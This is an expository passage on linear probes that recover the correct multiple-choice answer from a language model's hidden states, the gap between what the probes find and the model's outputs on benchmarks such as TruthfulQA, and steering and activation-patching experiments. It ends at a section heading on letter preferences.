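# Linear probes for the answer a language model knows, and whether its output can be steered toward it

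## How a language model answers a multiple-choice question and how a linear probe reads it

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers often test these models with multiple-choice questions. The prompt labels each option with a letter, and the letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. The network computes many long lists of numbers while working out these probabilities, and a researcher can train a small separate classifier on those numbers to predict which option is correct. The classifier is called a linear probe if it only takes weighted sums of the numbers.

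The model and the probe sometimes disagree. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers A. Melbourne, B. Sydney, C. Canberra and D. Perth. The model outputs B. A linear probe whose only input is a list of numbers the model computed while producing B picks C, the correct answer. Researchers want to know whether the model in such cases had the right answer in some usable form but failed to output it. They also ask whether changing the model's internal numbers as it runs, without retraining it, can make it output the probe's answer.

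### From the prompt to a letter

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual format as an instruction, the question, four lettered options, and closing words such as "The correct answer is:". Earlier tests appended each option's text to the question separately and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. The lettered format needs only one run of the model, but the model must also connect its answer to a letter, a step known as symbol binding. For example, if the question asks for the capital of Australia and option C is Canberra, the model has to arrive at Canberra and then connect it to the letter C.

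Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, d is about 4,000. The vectors then pass through a series of layers; Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32. In each layer, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately.

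Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any point it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all layers so far. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The value of the residual stream at one token after one layer is a hidden state, written h. A 60-token prompt in a 32-layer model therefore produces 1,920 hidden states.

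These models process text from left to right, so a hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. The hidden state at the end of the line for Melbourne holds no information about the later options, Sydney, Canberra and Perth. The last token of the prompt comes after all four options, and the model computes its answer from the hidden state there.

At that token the model rescales the final hidden state (a step called layer normalisation, LN) and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is one score, or logit, per token:

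scores = W_U · LN(h)

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. To grade the model, Wiegreffe and colleagues count whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's choice. The operation that picks the item with the largest value is called the argmax.

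### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe works much like that last step, with weights of its own. It takes a hidden state from some layer and calculates

p = softmax(Wᵀh + b)

where W has one column of d weights for each of the k options and b has one constant per option. The score for option C is the sum of all entries of h, each multiplied by its weight in C's column, plus C's constant. With four options and d = 4,096 the probe has 16,388 adjustable numbers, against some eight billion in the model. The option with the highest score is the probe's choice.

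The method comes from research on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a classifier of this form to successive layers of a trained network and fitted each one to the image labels without altering the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probe's error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest block they list.

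That fall occurs because the network gradually puts the information into a form from which a weighted sum can recover the label. A later layer cannot hold more information about the image than the image itself did. This is also why researchers prefer linear probes for language models. A hidden state depends on the whole prompt up to its token, so a powerful enough classifier might work out the answer itself from what the hidden state preserves of the question. A linear probe has little capacity to do that and has to rely mostly on what the model has already computed.

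However, a probe's accuracy does not depend entirely on what the network has learned. Using a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through layers with random, untrained weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Training a knowledge probe

A knowledge probe is a linear probe trained to predict the correct option. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) give a detailed recipe in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* and apply it to Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, among other models. The steps below follow their recipe, with one precaution added at the fourth step.

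1. Fix the prompt format. Models often favour a particular letter or position, so Park and colleagues tried 32 combinations of instruction, answer format and option symbol and kept the one that produced the most evenly spread answers. They also presented each question with its options in several orders, so that every position was correct equally often.
2. Run the model on every prompt and store the hidden state at one chosen token, at every layer. Park and colleagues use the last token of the answer prefix, for instance the opening bracket in "The correct answer is (".
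3. Attach to each stored hidden state the number of the correct option, from the answer key.
4. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets. The division should go by question and not by prompt. Otherwise the same question could appear in training with one order of options and in the test with another, and the probe could profit from recognising it.
5. Fit W and b at each layer so as to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the training examples, with p the probability that the probe gives to the correct option. This problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out: the fitting cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.
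6. Choose the layer by accuracy on the validation set.
7. Measure accuracy on the test set, which has played no part in the fitting or in the choice of layer.

Held-out data are especially important because the probe has so many inputs. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, Park and colleagues trained on 2,208 examples. A linear classifier with about 4,000 inputs can fit almost any labelling of that many examples, even a random one, so a high score on the training set is no evidence that the probe works.

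A common precaution is to penalise large weights. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) does this and sets the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, in which each part of the training data is held out in turn to test a probe trained on the rest. It keeps all the options of a question in the same part.

### Two sets of labels for one hidden state

Park and colleagues train a second probe, the prediction probe, on the same hidden states, but they label each question with the option the model output instead of the correct option. The prediction probe has the same formula and number of weights as the knowledge probe. If the model answered every training question correctly, the two sets of labels would be identical, and the same fitting procedure would produce identical probes. Any systematic difference between the probes therefore comes from the questions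 the model got wrong.

The prediction probe also helps in choosing the layer. At layers where it performs poorly, a weighted sum cannot yet recover the model's coming output. Park and colleagues consider only layers where the prediction probe is right on more than 85% of validation questions, and from those they choose the one where the knowledge probe is most accurate.

An invented example shows how the probe's choice can differ from the model's. The hidden state has three entries instead of 4,000, h = (1, 2, −1), and the constants b are zero. The table gives a knowledge probe's weights for each option, the resulting scores, and the scores the model assigns to the four letters at its last layer.

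| Option | Probe's weights | Probe's score | Probe's probability | Model's score | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Melbourne | (0.2, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.0 | 9% | 14.0 | 5% |
| B. Sydney | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 23% | 16.5 | 67% |
| C. Canberra | (0.0, 0.8, −0.4) | 2.0 | 63% | 15.5 | 25% |
| D. Perth | (−0.3, 0.0, 0.2) | −0.5 | 5% | 13.5 | 3% |

The probe's score for Canberra is 0.0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + (−0.4) × (−1) = 2.0. Raising e to each of the four scores gives 1.00, 2.72, 7.39 and 0.61, which add up to 11.71, so Canberra's probability is 7.39 / 11.71, or 63%. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so it doesn't matter that the model's scores are all larger than the probe's.

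The probe scores C highest, but the model answers B. A well-fitted prediction probe, which applies its own weights to the same three numbers, would score B highest, matching the model's answer. So the same hidden state can yield both the correct answer and the wrong answer the model is about to give, depending on the probe's weights.

Agreement is the share of questions on which the probe and the model choose the same answer, and this question would lower it. Park and colleagues call this kind of discrepancy the knowledge-prediction gap. The gap can be partial, as in the example, where the model still gives Canberra a quarter of the probability, more than it gives Melbourne and Perth together.

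### Scoring the options one at a time

The probe described so far is a k-way probe. It takes one hidden state at the end of the prompt and returns k scores at once. Its columns stand for places in the list, so the probe has no separate category for Canberra, only one for "the third option". A researcher can instead train a probe with a single weight vector w that judges one option at a time as correct or incorrect, using

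p = σ(wᵀh + b)

where σ, the logistic function, squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1.

Wong and colleagues apply such a probe at the line break after each option, so one run of the model yields four hidden states and four scores. They trained it on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, 2,365 of which have four options, using Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. A per-option probe does not depend on the number of options. However, because the model processes text from left to right, it computes the hidden state used to score Melbourne before it reaches Sydney.

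Accuracy is misleading here because three in four options are incorrect, so a probe that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time. Wong and colleagues therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly drawn correct option gets a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

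They also report how often the highest-scoring option within a question is correct, which can differ from the AUROC. Suppose the correct option scores 0.4 on one question and the three incorrect options score 0.3, while on another question the correct option scores 0.9 and the three incorrect options score 0.8. The top option is correct both times, but the AUROC is only 0.75 because the correct option at 0.4 ranks below the three incorrect ones at 0.8.

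The paper describes its labels inconsistently. Its definitions count an option as positive if it is correct, but its description of the training refers to the option that the model will select. The difference matters only on questions that the model answers incorrectly, where it determines whether the probe is a knowledge probe or a prediction probe. This makes the results hard to use as evidence about wrong answers.

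Another design gives the model the question with one answer option at a time and classifies each pair as correct or incorrect. It grew out of research on true and false statements. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran two models on 6,084 statements about six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden states, and tested it on a topic left out of training. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. OPT-6.7b, one of the two models, was about 54% accurate when they gave it a few labelled examples and had it judge the statements in words.

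Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe, so its success does not show that a weighted sum would have been enough. Later researchers built linear classifiers for the task, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) interprets their work as suggesting a "truth direction", a line in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate. The paper also notes that Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements.

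*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim et al., 2026) applies the approach to multiple-choice questions. It trains a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the question-answer text, using one correct and one incorrect answer per question. Where possible, the incorrect answer is one the model generated. The paper keeps the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set. A related test, modelled on Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, scores all four options and selects the highest-scoring one. Each input in that test contains the question and a single option, so the model has no option letters to bind to answers and no alternatives to compare.

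Such a test requires four runs of the model, compared with one for the k-way probe. Its hidden states also come from different texts than the prompt the model answered, so a disagreement between probe and model may reflect the change of format as well as anything that went wrong between hidden state and output.

The absolute values of the headline measures in *LUMOS* are not directly comparable, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. For facts about entities that appear only once in the training data, *LUMOS* contrasts 84% inside the model with 54% in its answers. The 54% is an accuracy, while the 84% is the average score that the linear probe gives to correct answers. A probe that gave 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would also reach 84%.

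### What "knowledge" means here

When the knowledge probe identifies the correct option, Park and colleagues treat the model as having that knowledge in "linearly accessible" form, meaning that a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries is enough to pick out the correct option. This working definition can be disputed, because the probe is trained on an answer key and some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from the model's knowledge. Wong and colleagues add the standard caution that the model may not use a signal that a probe can decode. A correct result on a single question is also weak evidence of knowledge, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Accuracy over many questions is stronger evidence.

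### Steering in one formula

Whether the model can make use of what the probe finds is partly a question for experiment, since a researcher can change a hidden state and observe what happens to the output. Steering means changing hidden states while the model runs, with the weights left as they are. Its basic form is

h′ = h + a v

where v is a direction, that is, a vector of the same length as h, and a is a number that sets the strength. The researcher chooses the layer and the tokens at which to make the addition, and the model continues its computation from h′. One choice for v is the probe direction, the weight vector of a probe. Another is the mean difference, the average hidden state of one class of examples minus the average of the other.

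Adding av to the hidden state h changes a linear probe's score wᵀh at the same layer by exactly a wᵀv. In the example above, if v is the probe's weight vector for Canberra and a is 0.5, the new hidden state is (1, 2.4, −1.2) and the probe's score for Canberra rises from 2.0 to 2.4.

A similar calculation cannot give the effect on the model's answer, because the remaining layers, which turn h′ into scores for the four letters, are not linear. If those layers don't use the direction v, the model will still output B. If they use it for something other than choosing an option, the addition will change that instead.

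## How often the probe is right when the model's answer is wrong

Park and colleagues compared the knowledge probe with the model on eleven benchmarks. They scored both on the same prompts, with the same options in the same order, and took the probe's input from the model's own run on each prompt. On some benchmarks the probe beats the model by about 20 percentage points, but on others it gets wrong nearly all the questions the model gets wrong.

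### Three measures of the gap

The accuracy gain is the knowledge probe's accuracy minus the model's.

The second measure, agreement, is whether the probe and the model pick the same answer, correct or not. They agree if both pick Sydney, and they disagree if the probe picks Perth and the model picks Sydney, even though both answers are wrong.

The third measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the option probabilities and not only the top choice. If p_M(i) is the model's probability for option i and p_K(i) is the knowledge probe's, then

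KL(p_M ‖ p_K) = Σᵢ p_M(i) · log(p_M(i) / p_K(i))

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It grows when the probe gives low probability to options that have high probability under the model. In the earlier example, where the model gave Sydney 67% and the probe gave it 23%, the divergence is 0.43.

However, the divergence can be large even when the model and the probe choose the same answer. Suppose the model gives Canberra 99% and the probe gives it 60%, with the remainder spread evenly over the other three options. Both choose Canberra, but the divergence is 0.46. The measure therefore partly reflects how confident the model is. For Qwen2.5 7B, the divergence is about the same on a set of social science questions (0.72) as on a set of logic puzzles (0.70), although agreement is 96% on the first and 70% on the second. Accuracy and agreement are more useful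 for working out how many wrong answers the probe would correct.

### Results on eleven benchmarks

Three of the benchmarks test reasoning. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and the two sets from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) cover logic puzzles and language tasks. Five test knowledge: three groups of exam subjects from MMLU, the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, and the biomedical research questions of PubMedQA. The remaining three are TruthfulQA and two parts of BBQ, a social bias benchmark in which the correct answer is often that the question can't be answered from the text.

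Park and colleagues trained a separate probe for each benchmark. The test sets range from 2,208 prompts for TruthfulQA to 15,104 for the MMLU humanities subjects. These totals include the same question several times, once for each order of its options. When a BBH or TruthfulQA question had more than four options, they kept the correct one and drew three of the others at random.

The table compares Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It gives each model's accuracy in per cent, the probe's gain in percentage points, agreement in per cent, and KL divergence. KL divergences are comparable only between benchmarks with the same number of options.

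| Benchmark (options) | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, Llama | Gain, Qwen | Gain, Llama | Agreement, Qwen | Agreement, Llama | KL, Qwen | KL, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (4) | 47.8 | 32.6 | +2.5 | +4.1 | 60.3 | 53.7 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| BBH-Algorithmic (4) | 51.0 | 45.1 | +4.4 | +5.5 | 69.6 | 62.1 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| BBH-NLP (4) | 61.1 | 59.6 | +5.1 | +3.9 | 69.8 | 73.9 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
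| MMLU Humanities (4) | 59.9 | 58.6 | +2.6 | +3.4 | 78.5 | 77.9 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| MMLU Social Sciences (4) | 78.8 | 74.0 | +0.2 | −0.6 | 95.9 | 90.5 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| MMLU STEM (4) | 65.2 | 54.7 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| ARC-Challenge (3) | 90.9 | 85.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| PubMedQA (3) | 72.3 | 75.7 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 89.8 | 96.4 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| TruthfulQA (4) | 58.8 | 56.7 | +21.3 | +19.6 | 61.8 | 62.1 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
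| BBQ-Age (3) | 83.2 | 59.9 | +9.3 | +29.3 | 84.0 | 59.2 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| BBQ-Religion (3) | 79.6 | 67.6 | +0.7 | +10.6 | 98.5 | 79.1 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The probe gains about 20 points over both models on TruthfulQA. The gains are 2.5 to 5.5 points on the reasoning sets and close to zero on the knowledge sets, apart from about 3 points on the humanities subjects. The BBQ results depend heavily on the model. On the religion questions, the probe gains 10.6 points over Llama but 0.7 over Qwen.

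The random choice of wrong options cannot explain the TruthfulQA gain. When Park and colleagues redrew those options ten times, the models' accuracy on TruthfulQA and BBH-Algorithmic had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.6 points. A gain of a few tenths of a point on the other benchmarks is probably too small to mean anything.

Park and colleagues suggest that the models are biased toward giving a definite answer even when they should abstain. They report that the model picked "undetermined" on 13–27% of BBQ questions, compared with 38–51% for the probes. They attribute these figures to Qwen, but the accuracies printed with them match Llama's results on TruthfulQA and BBQ-Age. The gap could also arise because the probes are trained on labels in which "undetermined" is often correct on BBQ, while the model answers without having seen any solved examples.

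The probes and the models are compared on the same questions and prompts, but only the probes were trained on thousands of labelled prompts (15,000 for the humanities subjects). Park and colleagues chose the prompt format for its even spread of answers rather than its accuracy, so the models might have scored higher with another format.

Even when the probe is only slightly more accurate than the model's own answers, the model may be capable of much higher accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B picks the correct option on 48% of the prompts and the probe on 50%. When Park and colleagues removed the options and let the model write its answer freely, its accuracy was 92%, presumably because it could work through the arithmetic first. Most of those answers are probably not in the hidden state at the end of the prompt, in linear or any other form, because the model computes them as it writes.

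### How many wrong answers the probe corrects

The accuracy gain is the share of answers the probe corrects minus the share it changes from right to wrong. A gain of 20 points could mean that the probe corrects 20% of the answers and makes none wrong, or that it corrects 28% and makes 8% wrong. The rate of agreement between the probe and the model's answers limits how large these two shares can be.

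Let M be the model's accuracy, P the probe's accuracy and D the share of questions on which they disagree. Let r be the share on which only the probe is right, and m the share on which only the model is right. Questions that both answer correctly count equally towards P and M, so

r − m = P − M

If only one of them is right, they must have chosen different options. These questions are therefore all among the disagreements:

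r + m ≤ D

Combining the two gives r ≤ (D + P − M)/2 and m ≤ (D − P + M)/2.

For Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, the model's accuracy M is 56.7%, the probe's accuracy P is 76.3%, and their disagreement rate D is 100% − 62.1% = 37.9%. The probe alone is right on 19.6% to 28.75% of the questions, and the model alone on 0% to 9.15%. Always following the probe instead of the model would raise accuracy by 19.6 points, but could lose almost one correct answer for every three gained.

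Llama gets 43.3% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, and by the same calculation, the probe is right on 45% to 66% of those questions. Random guessing would get 25% of them right. The next table applies the calculation to some of the other results.

| Model and benchmark | Only the probe is right | Only the model is right | Share of the model's wrong answers on which the probe is right |
|---|---|---|---|
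| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 19.6–28.8% | 0–9.2% | 45–66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 21.3–29.8% | 0–8.5% | 52–72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 2.5–21.1% | 0–18.6% | 5–40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU STEM | 0.2–4.6% | 0–4.4% | 0–10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 0–0.8% | 0–0.8% | 0–8% |

On GSM8K the range includes 25%, so, judging by the totals, the probe may do no better than guessing on the questions Qwen gets wrong. On MMLU STEM the probe fails on at least nine in ten of the questions Llama gets wrong, even though it was trained on 10,040 prompts from the same subjects. Llama either does not know those answers or does not represent them in a form that a weighted sum can recover at that token.

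### Larger models

Park and colleagues repeated the TruthfulQA comparison with four other models, including three sizes of Qwen3. The last column of the table uses the same bounds as before.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Gain | Agreement | Share of the model's wrong answers on which the probe is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 40.7% | 69.5% | 28.8 | 46.6% | 49–69% |
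| Qwen3 4B | 56.5% | 78.7% | 22.2 | 60.0% | 51–71% |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6% | 85.8% | 14.2 | 76.0% | 50–67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.5% | 89.1% | 9.6 | 82.2% | 47–67% |

The gain falls from 22.2 points at 4 billion parameters to 9.6 at 32 billion, but the range in the last column hardly changes. Larger models make fewer mistakes on TruthfulQA, and the probe is still right on roughly half or more of the questions they get wrong. The smaller gain is therefore weak evidence that larger models are better at using what the probe finds.

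Park and colleagues suggest instead that small models trained by distillation (to imitate a larger model) may acquire knowledge that they then fail to use in their answers. From the 4B to the 32B model, the model's accuracy rises by 23 points and the probe's by only about 10. They add that distillation cannot be the only cause, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they class as non-distilled, show gaps of 28.8 and 19.6 points.

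On GSM8K, by contrast, the probe is slightly less accurate than Qwen3 4B (46.7% against 47.1%) and clearly less accurate than Qwen3 14B (56.6% against 63.5%). The probe and the 14B model agree on 63.5% of the questions, so replacing the model's answers with the probe's would change between 6.9% and 21.7% of all answers from right to wrong, and at most 14.8% from wrong to right. The probe is probably less accurate partly because it reads an intermediate layer, and the later layers can still improve the answer.

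The *LUMOS* experiments also found a gap that shrinks as models get larger, for facts about entities that appear only once in the training data. Ye and colleagues tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public. The fairest comparison uses the classifier that, like the model, picks one of the four options. With the 7B model, the classifier was right on 75.7% of the questions about these entities and the model's output on 53.6%. With the 32B model, the figures were 79.4% and 68.2%. For the most common entities, the gap was only 4 points at 7B and less than 1 point at 32B.

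The classifier's higher scores may not always reflect what the model knows. As a control in the same study, Ye and colleagues also used two sets of questions about events after the models' release, keeping only those that all three sizes of the model had failed in open-ended form. On the set drawn from Wikipedia's current events, the classifier scored 52.9% with the 7B model, while the model's output scored 32.9%. This selection lowers the model's score, but the model can hardly have stored facts about events that had not yet happened, so the classifier must have used something else, perhaps hints in the wording of the options. On the other set, a news quiz, the classifier did about as well as the 7B model's output and worse than the outputs of the two larger models.

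### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

Much of the earlier work on probes tested whether a single statement or answer was true. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined disagreement between probes and outputs. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the point that probing a model's hidden states and asking the model directly can give different answers.

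In such true-or-false tests, a probe can be more accurate than the model's answers without having any more information. Suppose a model gives every true statement a 90% probability of being true and every false statement 70%. These probabilities separate the two groups perfectly, but with a cut-off at 50% the model accepts every statement, so its accuracy is 50% if half of them are true. A probe learns where to put the cut-off from labeled examples, so it could reach 100% with the same information. The model in this example is poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often the statements are true.

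Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking answers to the same question. They take a set of candidate answers, form every pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate, and count how often a given score S puts the correct one higher:

K = (number of pairs with S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (number of all pairs)

Adding a constant to every score leaves K unchanged. K resembles the AUROC, except that it compares only answers to the same question. A stricter measure, K*, equals 1 if the score ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

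K can be computed for any score, so the same definition covers what the model outputs and what a probe finds inside it. Gekhman and colleagues speak of hidden knowledge when a score based on hidden states has a higher average K than every score based on the model's output probabilities. They tried three scores of the latter kind:

- the probability that the model would generate the answer;
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length;
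- the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked, known as P(True).

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, where the answers are hard to guess. For each question, each model generated 1,000 answers by random sampling, plus one by always taking the most probable token. If the dataset's correct answer was not among them, as happened for 64% of the questions, the researchers added it. Another language model labelled the candidates as correct or incorrect.

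The linear probe took as input the hidden state after the question and one candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They chose these questions because a probe trained on correct answers to easy questions and wrong answers to hard ones might learn only which questions are easy for the model. That would not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

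In one of the paper's examples, the question is which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of the candidate answers are correct and four are incorrect, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma's generation probability ranks three of the eight pairs correctly, P(True) ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. "Volvo Buses" never appeared among the 1,000 sampled answers. The probe ranked it first but gave it a score of only 0.465, so a true-or-false test with a cut-off at 0.5 would have rejected it.

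The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

This comparison changes only the score and keeps the model, question, candidates and labels the same. But the probe is the only score that was trained. The result also depends on which output-based scores the researchers included. P(True) was the best of the three in every case, and without it Llama's gap would have been much larger. A better way of asking the model might therefore shrink the gap further. The researchers' definition also averages K over different wordings of a question, but the experiment used only one wording to save compute.

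For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every incorrect one on about a sixth of these questions, or 9% of the full set. The 9% fell to 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the correct answer a generation probability below 1%. The probe's score comes from a hidden state computed after the model has read the correct answer, so the result is evidence that the model can recognise the answer, not that it had the answer ready beforehand. The multiple-choice probe has a similar limitation, since the correct option is already in the prompt.

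### Which wrong answers a probe can correct

A model that repeats the same wrong answer may have a different problem from one that gives a new answer each time. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) separated these cases by sampling 30 answers to each question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Their categories cover 96% of Mistral 7B Instruct's errors. The last column gives the range of AUROCs, across four models, for linear probes that predict the category from the hidden states of a single answer.

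| Category | What the 30 answers look like | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | At least half are refusals | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | At least half are correct | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | At least half are the same wrong answer | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | A correct and a wrong answer each appear at least 5 times, at similar rates | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

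Orgad and colleagues then used another linear probe, trained to detect wrong answers, to pick one of the 30 answers. For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, this made little difference when most of the answers were already correct. It raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some other groups, including questions on which the model usually repeated one wrong answer but gave the correct one at least once, and questions with two competing answers. They also report a large gain for questions with many different answers. That group is labeled in the paper as questions on which the correct answer never appeared, which is probably a mistake, because no selection method could find a correct answer there.

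The pattern partly follows from how the questions were sorted. If one wrong answer makes up more than half of the samples, choosing the most common answer always fails, and almost any other rule will do better. But a rule that only avoided common answers would lose accuracy on questions where the common answer is correct. The probe improved overall accuracy on TriviaQA and both of the other tasks tested, so it must have done more than avoid common answers.

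The probe chose from the same 30 answers as the simpler rules it was compared with, such as taking the most common answer. Unlike Gekhman and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues did not add the correct answer when it was missing, so their method cannot correct errors where the model repeats a wrong answer and never produces the right one. The AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 for consistently incorrect answers suggests that these errors are also hard to predict from the hidden states.

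## Where the answer is lost between the hidden state and the output

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to compare the options, choose one and output the matching symbol. A mistake at any of these steps could produce a wrong answer even when a probe can recover the right one from an earlier hidden state. Researchers have looked for these mistakes by testing what a probe can recover at each token and layer, and by altering parts of the computation to see whether the answer changes.

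### Choosing an option and naming it

Wong and colleagues trained four-way probes on the line break after the last option and on the tokens of the closing words that follow, "Answer: (". At the line break, before the model had processed any of the closing words, the probes could identify the winning option in the middle layers. At the closing words, they could do so only in later layers, where their accuracy rose sharply.

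In an ordinary prompt the third option always carries the letter C, so a probe might have learned either "the third option" or "the letter C". To tell which, Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters at random, kept the option texts in their original order and applied the probes without retraining them. If the options now read D. Melbourne, A. Sydney, B. Canberra and C. Perth, and Canberra is correct, a probe that tracks place should still predict its third class, while one that tracks letters should predict its second, which stood for B in training. At the line break after the last option, the probes tracked place in the middle layers and failed at every layer when scored by letter. Near the answer the result was reversed, and in the late layers the probes almost always gave the right letter. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first chooses an option by its place in the list and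 only later finds its letter.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the labels for these probes are the model's outputs or the correct options, as it is for its per-option probe, so it's unclear what happens on questions the model gets wrong. If the labels are the model's outputs, the probes detect an early commitment to an answer, right or wrong, and the mistakes would mostly come from choosing the answer. If the labels are the correct options, some mistakes could come from naming the answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the order of the two steps, but only weak evidence about which one fails.

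Wiegreffe and colleagues separately tested whether models can match an answer to its letter, using questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" The model only has to output the letter next to "yellow". Many models were perfect or nearly perfect on this test but far from perfect on MMLU and HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a short text. Their errors on those benchmarks are therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to connect answers to letters. Unusual symbols cause some trouble. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 1.5B first gave probability to A, B, C and D, which did not appear in the prompt, and switched to the right symbols only at layers 29 and 23 respectively.

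The gap also varies across benchmarks, which is another reason to doubt that naming an option is the main problem. Llama 3.1 8B has to name an option on every benchmark, yet the knowledge probe outscores it by about 20 points on TruthfulQA and by almost nothing on MMLU STEM. Question difficulty can't explain the contrast either, because the model is about equally accurate on both.

### Copying a signal from one prompt to another

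Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information that a probe recovers. A researcher runs the model on two versions of a prompt, copies part of a hidden state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's answer changes.

Wong and colleagues made the second version by moving either the letter or the text of the correct option. They measured the result with a quantity called faithfulness:

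faithfulness = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_second) / (ℓ_first − ℓ_second)

Here ℓ is the logit of the letter that was correct in the first version. A value of 0 means the copying had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the first run's logit.

Instead of copying a whole hidden state, they could copy only the part that their per-option probe measures. With w as the probe direction, scaled to length one, the patched state is

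h_patched = h_second + (wᵀh_first − wᵀh_second) w

This intervention gives the hidden state the same probe score as in the first run by changing only its component along w. It was applied at the line breaks after the correct option and the option it had swapped with. Options were matched across the two prompts either by text or by letter. The table gives the faithfulness, with the value for copying the whole hidden state in brackets.

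| Options matched by | Llama 3.2 3B, letter moved | Llama 3.2 3B, text moved | Qwen3 8B, letter moved | Qwen3 8B, text moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | −0.01 (1.02) | −0.28 (0.70) | 0.05 (0.76) | 0.00 (0.71) |
| Letter | 0.87 (0.94) | 0.75 (0.18) | 0.45 (0.72) | 0.38 (0.91) |

The paper infers that the probe's direction is tied to the symbol. A simpler reading also fits, which is that the direction marks an option as correct and the model uses that mark. Suppose Canberra is option C in the first prompt and option B in the second. Matching by text copies Canberra's score onto Canberra, which is correct in both prompts, so almost nothing changes. Matching by letter gives Canberra's high score to whichever option is now C and gives Canberra a wrong option's low score, so the output shifts toward C. On either reading, changing one direction at two tokens had a large effect on Llama's answer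 and a smaller one on Qwen's.

The four-way probes gave a different result. They could identify the winner at the line break after the last option, but when Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state that these probes depend on, the change had almost no effect there. It had a large effect only at the opening bracket just before the answer. The model may instead take its information from the line breaks after the individual options, or the probes may have detected a by-product of the choice. Wong and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of patching too closely, since one changes a single direction and the other changes several.

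### Preferences for letters and positions
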